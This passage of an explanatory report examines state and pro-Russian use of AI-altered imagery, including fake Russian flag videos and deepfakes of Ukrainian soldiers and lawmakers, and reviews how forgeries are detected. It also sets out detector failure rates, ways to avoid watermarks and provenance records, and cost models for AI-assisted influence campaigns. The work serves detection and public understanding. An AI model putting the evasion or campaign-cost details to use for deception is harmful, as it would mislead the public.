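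ISW thinks the true number is higher, because the software sometimes misses alterations that a trained observer can clearly see. That is likely, though a few of the suspected videos could be genuine footage of poor quality. ISW doesn't name the software or say how many flag videos it examined, so readers can't calculate what share were fake. The rise after June may be partly because analysts had learned what to look for.

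The software traced the altered footage to two video models: Sora, made by OpenAI, and Seedance, made by the Chinese company ByteDance. OpenAI had closed Sora's website and app on 26 April, so anyone who used it that summer presumably did so through its programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model. OpenAI reportedly planned to close the interface too on 24 September. ISW expected the makers to switch to Seedance or another model, so the shutdown was unlikely to stop them.

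### Who makes the videos

ISW has changed its view of who is behind the videos. In May 2026 it reported a wave of AI flag footage in the days before 9 May, when Russia celebrates its victory in the Second World War. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 10, 2026* (2026) took the footage's growing sophistication as a sign that the Kremlin was coordinating a campaign. By September ISW saw a "grassroots effort" by several bloggers and some units, and it dated the first AI-altered flag video it had observed to 11 June. The September analysis doesn't explain why that date excludes the May videos. ISW may have been separating fully AI-generated videos from real footage with a soldier added.

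The evidence better supports the later view, because the videos cluster around units with failures to hide. One blogger repeatedly posted altered or suspect footage that credited the 36th Motorized Rifle Brigade with seizing seven settlements more than ten kilometres ahead of the Russian front line. In March, before the first of these videos, a Ukrainian military observer reported that the command of the brigade's own army had investigated the brigade and found that it had exaggerated how much ground it held.

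A video that a regiment makes is state-linked even if nobody in Moscow ordered it, but a blogger's ties to the army are harder to show. In the Bilyi Kolodyaz case, another Russian blogger suggested that the original footage came from a private chat that the regiment's commander used. That would link the footage to the regiment but would not show who added the soldier.

Higher authorities at least helped spread the videos. The Defence Ministry, the state news agency TASS and the official channels of some units posted suspect footage. On 15 June, videos appeared showing Russian flags around Kostyantynivka and in the nearby village of Dovha Balka, which the ministry claimed to have captured the same day. ISW suspected that AI was used in these videos, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia fakes Kostiantynivka capture as reality tells a different story, ISW says* (2026). The Conflict Intelligence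 Team's *Sitrep for August 24-27, 2026* (2026) reports that map-makers were still recording small Russian advances around Dovha Balka in late August.

On 3 July Putin held a televised meeting with commanders who described exaggerated gains in Kostyantynivka, and at least four suspect flag videos from the city appeared that day and the next. The timing suggests that somebody coordinated the videos with the meeting, though units eager to please could have made them as soon as they heard the news. Putin also stressed to Trump in a telephone call on 4 July that Russia had captured the city, according to a Kremlin aide. There is no evidence that Trump saw the videos or believed the claim.

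### Lying to the general

The videos may often have been meant for superior officers, to support earlier reports of advances. Brigadier General Oleksandr Bakulin, who commands a Ukrainian corps in the area, told reporters in June that Russian commanders had already reported capturing Kostyantynivka and were now looking for evidence.

Russian sources describe the same practice. On 23 July the pro-war channel Donetskaya Pekhota wrote that a commander in the Southern Military District had long hidden his losses of territory by repeatedly sending his superiors flag videos. According to the channel, they caught him when he sent a video in which the soldier's legs did not touch the ground.

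NV's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* investigation, quotes a person familiar with the Kremlin on how a false claim moves up the chain of command. An officer boasts to a colonel, the colonel boasts to a general, and by the time the claim reaches the commander-in-chief, the troops are already retreating. The army then issues orders to hold the place and take the next one, though it has nobody there. The source added that "Stalin shot people for doing this".

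Putin demands advances no matter what, according to the people the newspaper interviewed, which gives officers a strong reason to invent them. Officers can do this without AI, and Russian bloggers called such false claims "pretty reports". But a superior who doubts a report can ask for video. Soldiers had to reach a place to film themselves planting a flag there. With AI, officers could produce the video without sending a patrol that might not come back.

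Superiors have reportedly punished some of the people responsible. On 30 July a Telegram channel that covers Russia's northern forces wrote that their commander, Colonel General Yevgeny Nikiforov, had dismissed the head of the regiment named in the Bilyi Kolodyaz video and one of the regiment's battalion commanders. A few days later the Defence Ministry nevertheless announced the "liberation" of Bilyi Kolodyaz, which the fake video was supposed to prove. Ukraine's General Staff said that Russian forces were still ten kilometres away.

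### The Dobropillya claim

By autumn, the official figures for Russian advances were far higher than those of map-makers. On 1 October Putin claimed that Russian forces had captured 1,301 square kilometres in September. ISW estimated that they had gained about 176 square kilometres and lost 256. Slivochny Kapriz, a Russian mapping project, put the expansion of Russian-held territory at 177 square kilometres. The altered videos had not persuaded these map-makers, even the Russian one, to accept the official version.

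In mid-October commanders told Putin that they had taken Dobropillya, and he announced its capture. The Defence Ministry published drone footage of soldiers holding Russian flags in the ruined city. One soldier waves a flag from the window of a badly damaged building, and partway through, the flag suddenly changes position, as though someone had attached the opposite edge to the pole. Ruslan Leviev, head of the Conflict Intelligence Team, told the *Financial Times* that neither video compression nor a faulty camera sensor could explain this, and that the fragment was undoubtedly fabricated.

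Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukraine's Presidential Office, said on 20 October that Dobropillya was still under Ukrainian control. Ukrainian troops still held positions in the city on 9 November, nearly three weeks after Putin's announcement. The video's maker is unknown, according to h.ua's *Російські військові використовували дипфейки для тверджень про захоплення Добропілля та Білого Колодязя* (2026), a Ukrainian digest of the coverage. The ministry made the claim official by publishing the video, but this doesn't show whether it knew that the footage was fake. A unit may have deceived the ministry.

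Ukrainian officials said that Russian soldiers were also still filming real flag plantings, creeping in pairs to the edges of villages around Dobropillya. Sources in Ukraine's military command told BBC News Ukraine in September that infiltration remained the main tactic, and that Russian units turned to AI when they could not get even a small group into a settlement.

Not all the fakes showed flags. On 15 November a Russian blogger posted a clip of a supposed artillery strike in the city of Druzhkivka and credited it to the 3rd Army Corps, which ISW had already linked to suspect videos. *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026) reports that ISW cited the clip as AI-doctored. At the end of November the closest Russian troops were still 1.4 kilometres from the road north from Dobropillya, according to *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (2026) in Jomini of the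 West, a private analyst's newsletter.

On 5 December the military analyst Rob Lee reported that the Russian command had recently removed another regimental commander for passing off AI-altered videos as evidence of advances. The regiment is part of the group of forces operating around Dobropillya. NV's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026) relays ISW's caution that the removal, even if it happened, could be an isolated case and not the start of a reform. Neither Lee's report nor the one from July has official confirmation.

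### Weeping soldiers and surrendering lawmakers

Other pro-Russian videos were aimed at a much larger public. In November 2025, during the battle for the city of Pokrovsk, dozens of AI-generated clips showed Ukrainian soldiers laying down their weapons or weeping on the way to the front. The clips drew millions of views, according to *As Ukraine battles for key city, pro-Russian accounts wage AI war*, an AFP report published by Prothom Alo. One account collected more than 300,000 likes before TikTok deleted it.

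The Pokrovsk clips were meant to make viewers respond to the soldiers' faces, so their makers did not need footage of the city. Some clips still carried Sora's logo. In one, a soldier with a cast on his leg walks without difficulty, and a stretcher seems to float. Several clips appeared to borrow the faces of Russian streamers, including Alexei Gubanov, a YouTuber living in exile, who complained that many people believed the one that used his. These flaws would have ruined a flag video meant for map-makers, but the Pokrovsk clips spread anyway.

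Many of the clips were meant for viewers outside Ukraine. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation found captions in several foreign languages, according to Kohanets's *Deepfake Blitz*. AFP found copies in a Serbian tabloid and in posts in Greek, Polish, French and other languages. Similar videos were still appearing in May 2026. That month, according to Euromaidan Press, a Facebook page posted a video of an invented Ukrainian soldier who said he had not been home for two years, and it drew more than 915,000 views.

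It is harder to establish who made the Pokrovsk clips. Ukrinform's *ISW rejects Russian claims that 'frontline in Ukraine will imminently collapse'* summarises an ISW analysis, which noted that a blogger with ties to the Kremlin had accused Russian state media of using AI to make fake surrender videos. The accusation deserves some attention because it came from inside the pro-war camp, but it does not identify particular clips or their makers. OpenAI told AFP that it had investigated but gave no details. It could probably have learned more than outsiders, because its records might show which accounts had made the clips. On the public evidence, the clips are pro-Russian, but nobody has shown that they are linked to the state.

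In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers appearing to call for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, counted about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). These fakes were probably easier to believe because few viewers would know a lawmaker's opinions as well as Ukrainians knew Zelensky's in 2022. The view count doesn't show how many viewers were Ukrainian or believed the videos, and the channels that spread the videos may not have made them.

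## How doctored pictures are found out

Most of the people who exposed the Russian flag videos did not have the original drone footage, so they had to look for faults in the altered version, such as a soldier three metres wide. Better video models will make fewer of these faults, but anyone who finds the original footage can still expose the alteration by comparing the two.

### Comparison with another picture

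An investigator compares the suspect picture with another of the same scene, which can be an earlier print, the next frame from the same camera or a shot by another photographer nearby. The investigator lays one over the other, lines up things that cannot have moved, such as a window frame, and looks for other differences. Hany Farid did this with the two photographs of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest. Compression interferes little with this method, because a blurry copy still shows that someone has been removed. Readers can also check the result themselves.

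Comparing a doctored picture with the original can expose the changes, but the original can be hard to find. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited pictures that had circulated online, and linked only 20 of them to the original photograph. Many of the others had no original, because a model had generated them in full. One of the 20 is an edited photograph that, according to the Chinese outlet Dazhong News, someone submitted as evidence of having cleared a fire hazard. The edit removed two parked vehicles, which few people would have suspected without seeing the original.

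Frames taken a few seconds apart also differ for innocent reasons, since people and smoke move. The investigator has to show that the passage of time cannot explain the difference.

### Searching a picture for copies of itself

Programs can search a picture for the repeats that cloning leaves. Christlein, Riess and colleagues (2012), in *An Evaluation of Popular Copy-Move Forgery Detection Approaches*, describe the steps that most of them share:

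1. Convert the picture to shades of grey.
2. Divide it into small overlapping blocks, each starting one pixel along from the last. With blocks 16 pixels wide, a picture of 3,000 by 2,300 pixels has (3,000 − 16 + 1) × (2,300 − 16 + 1) of them, or about 6.8 million.
3. Describe each block with a short list of numbers, chosen so that slight damage to the picture hardly changes them.
4. Find the block elsewhere in the picture whose list is most similar.
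5. Discard pairs that lie close together, because neighbouring patches of sky look alike anyway.
6. Calculate how far across and down each remaining pair is displaced, and keep only displacements that many pairs share.
7. Report a copy if the matching blocks join up into a large enough area.

The sixth step does the most to rule out coincidence. Two patches of smoke can easily look alike, but thousands of matching pairs with exactly the same offset, 240 pixels horizontally and 15 vertically, almost certainly come from copying.

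Iran's missile photograph from July 2008 shows what such a program looks for. iMediaEthics' *In an Iranian Image, a Missile Too Many* reproduces a comparison in which *The New York Times* circled two large sections of smoke that seemed to repeat others. The newspaper thought the added missile combined parts of two others, so a program should find two groups of matches, each shifted by a different distance or direction.

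Farid was more cautious at the time, saying in Scientific American's *Is That Iranian Missile Photo a Fake?* that the folds of smoke looked similar but their pixels did not line up exactly. Compression might have caused the mismatch, or missiles of the same type might produce similar plumes. He still called the picture almost certainly doctored, but thought the editor might have pasted in a missile from a separate launch.

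Christlein and colleagues tested 15 versions of the method on 48 untouched photographs and 48 with a copied patch. When the patch was a plain copy, 13 versions found every forgery, but only four were right more than 90% of the time when they reported one. Results worsened when the researchers added noise to the patch, resized it or shrank the whole picture. Under heavy compression, the share of correct reports from the versions that compare blocks gradually fell towards 50%, which is no better than guessing because half of the test pictures were forgeries.

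The method also doesn't show which region is the source. *Discriminating Original Region from Duplicated One in Copy-Move Forgery* (2019) notes that the usual output marks both regions alike. In the Iranian case, the Associated Press (AP) picture of the failed launch showed which was the source. The method can't detect an addition made by a generative model, because the model doesn't copy from elsewhere in the picture.

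### Error level analysis and the MH17 images

Error level analysis relies on how JPEG compresses photographs. The format saves space by rounding off fine detail in blocks of eight by eight pixels. The first save discards a lot, and later saves at the same quality change less and less. An analyst saves the picture again, subtracts the new version from the previous one and brightens the difference. A patch from a file with a different history may stand out because it changes more than its surroundings, for example by four units of brightness rather than one.

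But the difference also depends on what the picture shows. Sharp edges and rough textures lose more detail than smooth surfaces, so a cloud can stand out from a field in an undoctored photograph. Adding labels or sharpening the picture also creates differences. The method has no agreed threshold for how much difference is too much, so somebody has to judge.

This weakness became important in the dispute over who shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (MH17). On 17 July 2014 a missile hit the plane over a part of eastern Ukraine held by Russian-backed separatists, killing all 298 people aboard. Four days later Russia's Defence Ministry presented satellite images to suggest that Ukraine was responsible. One, dated 17 July, showed a Ukrainian base that a Buk missile launcher had left. Another with the same date showed two Buk launchers in a field south of the village of Zaroshchenske.

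Bellingcat's *Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images Released by the Russian Ministry of Defense* (2015) applied error level analysis to two satellite images. It concluded that someone had very probably added clouds to the image of a military base and altered the areas around the vehicles in the image of a field. The files also listed Photoshop as the software that last saved them, but this proves little, because the ministry had openly added labels.

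Jens Kriese, a professional image analyst, told *Der Spiegel* that error level analysis was a subjective method for hobbyists, and compared Bellingcat's use of it to reading tea leaves. He had a point, because Bellingcat's evidence that clouds do not normally stand out was one Google Earth picture of a similar cloud, from a file with a different history.

Bellingcat's stronger argument came from comparing the ministry's pictures with images of known date. A vehicle at the base was leaking fluid, and Google Earth images showed no puddle on 30 May 2014 and a large one on 19 June. The puddles in the ministry's two pictures of the base, dated 14 and 17 July, were smaller than that. A patch of ground that was bare in both pictures was also overgrown by 19 June. Bellingcat therefore dated the supposed 17 July picture to between 1 and 18 June. The ministry's picture of the field showed dark soil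 that had turned light by 16 July, so that picture was also older than the ministry said.

This argument depends on Google's dates being right, but not on anyone's reading of compression errors. In a follow-up that June, Bellingcat (2015) used a commercial satellite image of the base taken on 17 July itself, within 36 minutes of the time on the ministry's picture.

A year later, Dill, Lewis and colleagues (2016), arms control researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California, examined the images with Tungstène, a professional forensic program. It has separate filters for compression, random grain and repeated pixels. In the picture of the base, several filters showed a difference between the clouds and the rest of the image, and the researchers judged that the left-hand cloud had almost certainly been altered or added. In the picture of the field, the grain of the launchers was more like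 that of the ministry's labels than that of the ground.

Dill and colleagues concluded that both images were too heavily manipulated to have any value as evidence. They were less certain about the launchers, which someone may have pasted in or only sharpened. Their method was independent, but Bellingcat had invited Lewis to do the analysis, according to a Radio Free Europe report in the archive of the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group.

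The ministry could have settled the matter by releasing the original files. Instead, it published small, heavily compressed slides. Dill and colleagues note that governments and others often do this to hide manipulation.

### Light, perspective and place

Compression damages a picture's grain more than its geometry. In a scene lit only by the sun, straight lines drawn from each point of a shadow through the point that casts it should all meet at one spot. Edges that are parallel in the world, such as the two sides of a straight road, also converge on one spot in a photograph. A figure pasted in from another picture often breaks one of these rules. Analysts draw the lines because people are bad at judging shadows and perspective by eye.

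Shadow length also roughly indicates the time of day. On level ground, it equals the object's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. A man 1.8 metres tall casts a shadow about 3.1 metres long when the sun is at 30 degrees, but only about one metre long when it is at 60 degrees. If a photograph shows the longer shadow and its caption gives a time when the sun was at 60 degrees, the two don't match.

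Marco Langbroek, who tracks satellites, applied similar reasoning to the MH17 images. He worked out where a satellite could have been at the stated time and found that it could have seen the field only at a slant of 45 to 57.5 degrees above the horizontal. A reader's comment under Dill and colleagues' post quotes his finding that the launchers do not appear to fit that angle.

These tests need clear shadows or straight edges, and an overcast sky removes the shadows. They also can't detect an edit that doesn't change the geometry, such as the tears added to Levy Armstrong's face.

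Geolocation can expose a false caption, but it can't expose a fake soldier in a real place, as the flag videos showed. Failing to locate a fully generated scene doesn't prove that it is fake, because investigators often can't locate real pictures either.

### Trained detectors

A trained detector is a neural network trained on many pictures labelled as real or AI-made. It gives a new picture a score and classifies it as AI-made if the score is above a threshold. Detectors are fast and don't need an original for comparison, but they learn the traces left by the generators in their training data, and newer generators leave different traces.

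*DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes a detector catches and the share of real pictures it passes. Guessing scores 50%. Several detectors that scored between 91% and 96% on a test built with generators from 2022 or earlier scored between 52% and 79% on pictures from current models, and between 43% and 67% when a model had replaced only part of a real photograph.

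Compression can weaken detection even more. When *TextRich* (2026) compressed its test pictures moderately, much as social media sites do, the share of fakes caught by its best detector fell to nearly zero. The AI pictures in the test set were stored uncompressed and some of the real ones as JPEGs, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise the file format.

The test by Yu and colleagues came closest to the conditions a fact-checker faces. In October 2026 they ran 24 detectors, many of them from 2025 or 2026, on their 600 circulating fakes and on 638 real photographs of similar subjects. For 37% of the fakes, at least three-quarters of the detectors classified the image as real, so a second detector will often repeat the first one's mistake. Most of the detectors also missed some local edits to photographs whose originals they had correctly classified as real.

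General-purpose AI models did better on average than purpose-built detectors, partly because they can draw on facts about the world. The Chinese model Kimi classified a cropped picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake, and its explanation cited the sign's survival of the wildfire as well as oddities in the letters and flames. OpenAI's model classified the picture as real because the light and terrain looked right. Background facts help with famous landmarks, but a model has none about an activist's face during an arrest in Minnesota.

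When fakes are rare, most of the pictures that even a good detector flags are real. Suppose a newsroom receives 10,000 pictures, of which 100 (1%) are fake. The table applies the error rates that Yu and colleagues measured to these pictures.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Real pictures flagged | Correct alarms in 10,000 pictures | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
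| Average of ten purpose-built visual detectors | 27.6% | 11.6% | 28 | 1,148 | 2% |
| Average of eight general-purpose models | 51.9% | 5.6% | 52 | 550 | 9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best overall | 60.0% | 1.6% | 60 | 155 | 28% |

The formula for the last column is rp / (rp + f(1 − p)), where p is the share of fakes among the pictures, r is the share of fakes the detector catches, and f is the share of real pictures it labels fake. If half the pictures were fake, about 97% of those Gemini labelled fake would be fake. A detector is therefore more useful on pictures that somebody already has reason to doubt, such as flag videos from a regiment with a record of false claims, than on everything a newsroom receives.

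Yu and colleagues could include only fakes that somebody had already documented. Detectors may do worse on those that nobody has noticed.

### Watermarks and signed files

Detectors look for traces that a generator leaves by accident, while a watermark is a trace that its maker adds on purpose. Google's watermarking system, SynthID, changes a picture in ways too small to see, in a pattern that Google's software can recognise later.

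A much simpler scheme shows why this can work. A secret list assigns +1 to a random half of a picture's pixels and −1 to the other half, and each number is added to its pixel's brightness. Multiplying each pixel's brightness by its number and averaging the results gives about 0 for a picture without the watermark and about 1 for a picture with it. If brightness typically varies by 50 units, the average over a million pixels is uncertain by only 50 ÷ √1,000,000, or 0.05, so a result of 1 is unmistakable. If cropping leaves only 10,000 pixels, the uncertainty rises to 0.5 and the answer is doubtful.

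In January 2026, The Intercept used SynthID to test the White House's picture of Levy Armstrong. The first test indicated that someone had altered the picture with Google's AI tools, and the outlet reported this. Google then asked for further tests, which gave inconsistent results, including one that the picture was authentic. A Google spokesperson said the company was trying to understand the discrepancy but did not answer repeated questions about it. Two days after publication, The Intercept changed its article and headline.

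If a watermark has been weakened, a test could give different results on different copies of the picture, as in the simple scheme, but nobody outside Google can tell whether that happened here. No watermark test can show that a picture is authentic. If SynthID finds nothing, the picture may still have been edited with another company's model or with Photoshop.

Provenance data documents how a picture was made and edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program that follows the standard writes a record of what it did, including any use of AI. It then calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the picture changes, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then use software to recalculate the hash and check the signature, which shows whether the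 picture or the record has changed since signing.

People can remove the record, though. A screenshot doesn't include it, and many websites strip it when users upload a file. Most genuine pictures have no such record either, so its absence is hardly suspicious. A valid signature shows which device or program made the file, but not whether the scene was staged, so a C2PA camera would have signed the staged footage from Theresienstadt too.

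Neither watermarks nor provenance records can constrain a government that chooses its own tools, because it can run an open model on its own computers without a watermark and publish the result without a record. Watermarks therefore mostly identify people who had no strong reason to avoid them. Some state users are still careless enough to get caught. Detection software traced videos from Russian units to commercial models, for example.

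### What the law requires of public bodies

The European Union has required labels under Article 50 of its AI Act since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that an amendment in July postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 but kept the date for labelling. The amendment gave companies whose generators were already on the market until 2 December 2026, which has now passed, to add machine-readable marks to their output.

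According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a public authority that uses AI to make a deepfake must tell viewers so in a way they can see or hear, and a hidden watermark is not enough. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the AI Act. The Act's definition of a deepfake also covers realistic objects, places and events, so it would include a fake explosion at a prison.

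The duty to disclose doesn't depend on an intention to deceive. Obvious satire still needs a disclosure, though a lighter one that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission also says a picture may count as a deepfake even if it would mislead only part of its foreseeable audience, such as children or the elderly. The consultant Zach Henry accepted that some grandparents might believe the arrest picture, and under these guidelines that would be a reason to label it.

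The rules leave several gaps for governments:

- Staged scenes, false captions and retouching without AI need no label.
- The duty does not apply to AI that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crimes. According to the text of the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes is outside it altogether. An army could argue that its war videos qualify.
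- Private supporters who make deepfakes in their own time and post them on social media are exempt.
- Fines can reach €15 million, or 3% of worldwide turnover for a company if that is higher, but only €750,000 for the EU's own institutions. Each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined.

The guidelines also cover organisations outside the EU that post deepfakes on the open internet. In principle this could include a foreign ministry with an account on X, but a European regulator would probably struggle to collect the fine. The White House posted the arrest picture before the duty to label deepfakes began, and the Act does not require labels on older ones.

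### Whether exposure deters a government

The clearest penalties have come from news agencies, which withdrew the Iranian and North Korean pictures and, in AP's case, stopped using the Pentagon's photographs for a time. A withdrawal hurts a government that needs the agency's reputation and subscribers. The Revolutionary Guards' media arm had replaced its four-missile picture with the three-missile one by the next day, according to an AP report that the Philadelphia television station 6abc published. The White House had less to lose because it posts directly to millions of followers, and it left the altered arrest picture up.

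Russia's behaviour over MH17 suggests exposure alone does little. On 30 July 2014, nine days after the briefing, a Ukrainian news agency published the Ukrainian security service's finding that the satellite images were fake. Two days later the Defence Ministry accused the Ukrainians of doctoring their own evidence, and reissued the picture of the launchers at higher quality. It also gave a version of that picture to the Dutch investigators. In May 2015 the newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* printed a report by Russian military engineers that used the ministry's images to help work out where the missile came from. In 2017, two years after Bellingcat's report, the ministry published a picture from a mobile game as evidence against the United States.

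Fear of exposure may have deterred some governments, but nobody can count the pictures that a press office decided not to alter. Exposure can also teach forgers which mistakes to avoid. In the harshest punishments reported, Russian regimental commanders lost their posts over AI-altered flag videos. If those reports are right, their own superiors punished them for deceiving the army.

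## What generative tools do to the cost of a campaign

A government that doesn't mind being exposed still has to pay for its campaign. According to the cost hypothesis, generative tools make campaigns so much cheaper that their size and kind change. This is hard to check because propagandists don't publish what they spend. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, knew of only one earlier public attempt to model the costs, and built a new model for short social media posts. The model covers only text and uses 2023 prices, but the same arithmetic works for pictures.

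### The price of a post

A person who earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts an hour costs w/L per post. Musser took both numbers from job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll farms, offices whose staff post under invented names. Pay ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, and output from 5 to 25 posts an hour. Across these ranges, a post written by a person costs $0.44 on average.

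With a language model, the same employee prompts the model, reads what comes back and picks out what is good enough. The cost then depends on three more numbers:

- α is how many times faster the employee can prompt and review than write.
- p is the share of the model's posts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit.
- IC is the cost of running the model once.

Each usable post costs

(w/(αL) + IC) / p

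The part in brackets is the cost of one attempt. Dividing by p adds the cost of the failures. If one attempt in four is usable, each usable post takes four attempts on average.

The model saves money when this is less than w/L. Multiplying both sides by pL/w gives 1/α + IC × L/w < p. Running a model costs very little compared with paying a person, so the second term is small. Without it, the condition is α > 1/p, which means the speed-up has to be greater than the number of attempts it takes to get one usable post.

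The table uses w/L = $0.44, α = 6 and IC = $0.01.

| Share of posts usable (p) | Cost of a usable post | Compared with $0.44 by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.08 | 81% less |
| 0.75 | $0.11 | 75% less |
| 0.5 | $0.17 | 62% less |
| 0.25 | $0.33 | 24% less |
| 0.15 | $0.56 | 26% more |

With these inputs, the model breaks even when 19% of its posts are usable. Musser's figure is higher, about 25%, because it is the average of 10,000 results, each calculated from inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. Some of those draws assume that employees review posts only twice as fast as they write them. At least half the posts must then be usable to break even, which raises the average. The threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 51%.

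Musser estimates that a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million if 75% of the generated posts are usable, roughly two-thirds of the cost of writing them by hand. The saving could be as low as $430,000 or as high as $9.4 million. Some real campaigns have been this large. Twitter's incomplete public data through 2021 attribute about 17 million posts each to networks tied to Serbia and Saudi Arabia, and about five million to Russia.

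The weakest input is α, because nobody had measured how fast a propagandist reviews machine-written posts. Musser used a range of 2 to 10, based on studies of programmers who accept or reject suggested code. Judging whether a post sounds like it came from an angry voter in Ohio may be faster than checking code, or slower if the reviewer has never been to Ohio.

Most of the remaining cost is the reviewer's pay. At p = 0.5, a free model would lower the cost of a post only from about 17 cents to 15. Removing the reviewer saves far more, since each attempt then costs about one cent, and an operator recovers a $1,000 setup cost after about 2,300 posts, but nobody catches the mistakes. Musser thinks full automation suits campaigns that aim to distract people, where the quality of any one post hardly matters.

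### From posts to pictures

Text models have become much cheaper since Musser wrote. At the 2023 price of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, a 650-word article cost about five cents. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of 300 articles from Google's Gemini at 30 cents, or a tenth of a cent each. A Chinese content service would charge about $4,500 for the same number. This comparison leaves out the cost of checking the articles. If someone on Musser's middle wage of $5.47 an hour spent five minutes on each one, the total would be about $137, nearly all of it wages. That is still 97% less than the content service would charge.

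Musser notes that the model also applies to pictures if the review includes any touching up by a designer. Prices for image and video models vary between companies and change often, so it is more useful to calculate the highest price at which a model still saves money. Rearranging the condition gives

IC < (w/L) × (p − 1/α)

Suppose a designer earning $5.47 an hour needs an hour to make a composite by hand, reviewing a generated picture takes a sixth of that time (α is 6), and one generated picture in four is usable. The model then saves money if generating each attempt costs less than about 46 cents. For a video clip that takes an eight-hour day to make by hand, the limit is about $3.65 per attempt. If half the results are usable, the limits rise to $1.82 for the picture and $14.59 for the clip.

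An α of 6, the time needed to make an item by hand divided by the time needed to request and inspect a generated one, is probably far too low for pictures. A tweet takes a few minutes to write and nearly as long to prompt for and read, but a composite can take an hour to make and half a minute to request and inspect, which would make α 120. With a free tool, generating pictures would then cost less than making them by hand even if 99 in 100 were useless. Half a minute is too short, though, to check a picture for the faults that investigators look for, such as the one that exposed the picture of the three-metre soldier.

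Generative tools cut the cost of a picture only for a propagandist who would otherwise have made one by hand. Someone who would have copied an old photograph and written a false caption saves nothing by generating a new one.

### A propaganda site that switched to AI

Musser's model estimates potential savings, while the website DCWeekly is a real case of an operation adopting AI. The site posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian operation that planted false stories, many about Ukrainian corruption, among ordinary news. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025; not the study of Taiwan and India with the same title) compares the site's output before and after it began using AI, which was possible because the switch was easy to detect. Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the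 Russian broadcaster RT, and replaced the source's name with its own. From that day the wording was new, and one article ended with a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch as before it. The researchers left the two months just before the switch out of this comparison because output had dropped then, and including them would have exaggerated the effect.

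The subjects changed too. The researchers used software to estimate the mix of topics in each article, and scored the mix on a scale where a single-topic article gets 0. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which shows that individual articles combined more topics, but not that the site as a whole covered more. Its sources are better evidence of breadth, since the site began to draw on Fox News and a range of Russian state media. Crime and guns also came up more often, even after the researchers accounted for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

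Wack and colleagues tested whether quality had suffered by showing 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after it. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

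Wack and colleagues do not know what the site cost to run. They also can't rule out that its operators changed something else in September, such as the number of staff, and the shift in topics may have been an accident. Before the switch, nobody at DCWeekly was writing much, and copying an article costs even less than having a model rewrite it, so cheaper writing can't explain the extra output. A wider choice of material is a more likely explanation. A site that only copies needs sources that already share its slant, but a model can give that slant to a Fox News report or translate a Russian one. Notes left in some articles show that the operators asked for a cynical tone about the US government and NATO, and that a model also scored articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to use.

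Those notes also suggest that nobody read every article before it went online. DCWeekly seems not to have used a reviewer like the one Musser describes, and the leftover notes became evidence against it.

The study concerns text. The rewritten articles carried the same pictures as the originals, so for images the site went on copying.

### Operation Overload

The nearest visual counterpart is a pro-Russian campaign that researchers call Operation Overload or Matryoshka. It has made fake news items since 2023, usually under the logos of real media outlets, and several groups, including Microsoft, consider it aligned with the Russian government. Gilbert reports in *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* that the Finnish company CheckFirst and the British non-profit Reset Tech counted 230 distinct items from July 2023 to June 2024, about 19 a month, and 587 from September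 2024 to May 2025, at least 65 a month. The items included pictures, videos, QR codes and fake websites, and the researchers said that most of the later ones involved AI.

The number of videos rose from 150 to 367, but their share of all items stayed at a little under two-thirds because the operators made more of everything else too. They also made several versions of the same story, such as a picture, a video and a fake website supporting one claim.

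The tools were ordinary consumer products. Detection software gave a 99% likelihood that some of the pictures, including scenes of Muslim migrants rioting in Berlin and Paris, came from Flux, an image generator made by the German company Black Forest Labs. The researchers then got very similar pictures with prompts such as "angry Muslim men". For video, the operators often started from real footage and cloned a voice. In February 2025 they took a clip of Isabelle Bourdon, a researcher at the University of Montpellier, talking about a prize she had won, and replaced the soundtrack with one that urged Germans to riot and vote for the far-right AfD.

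This evidence is weaker than the evidence on DCWeekly because it is unclear when the campaign adopted AI. The campaign may have had more money or staff in the second period, which included elections in the United States and Germany. The researchers had also been following it longer by then and may have become better at finding its work. Still, the campaign more than tripled its monthly output using free tools, which is consistent with the cost hypothesis.

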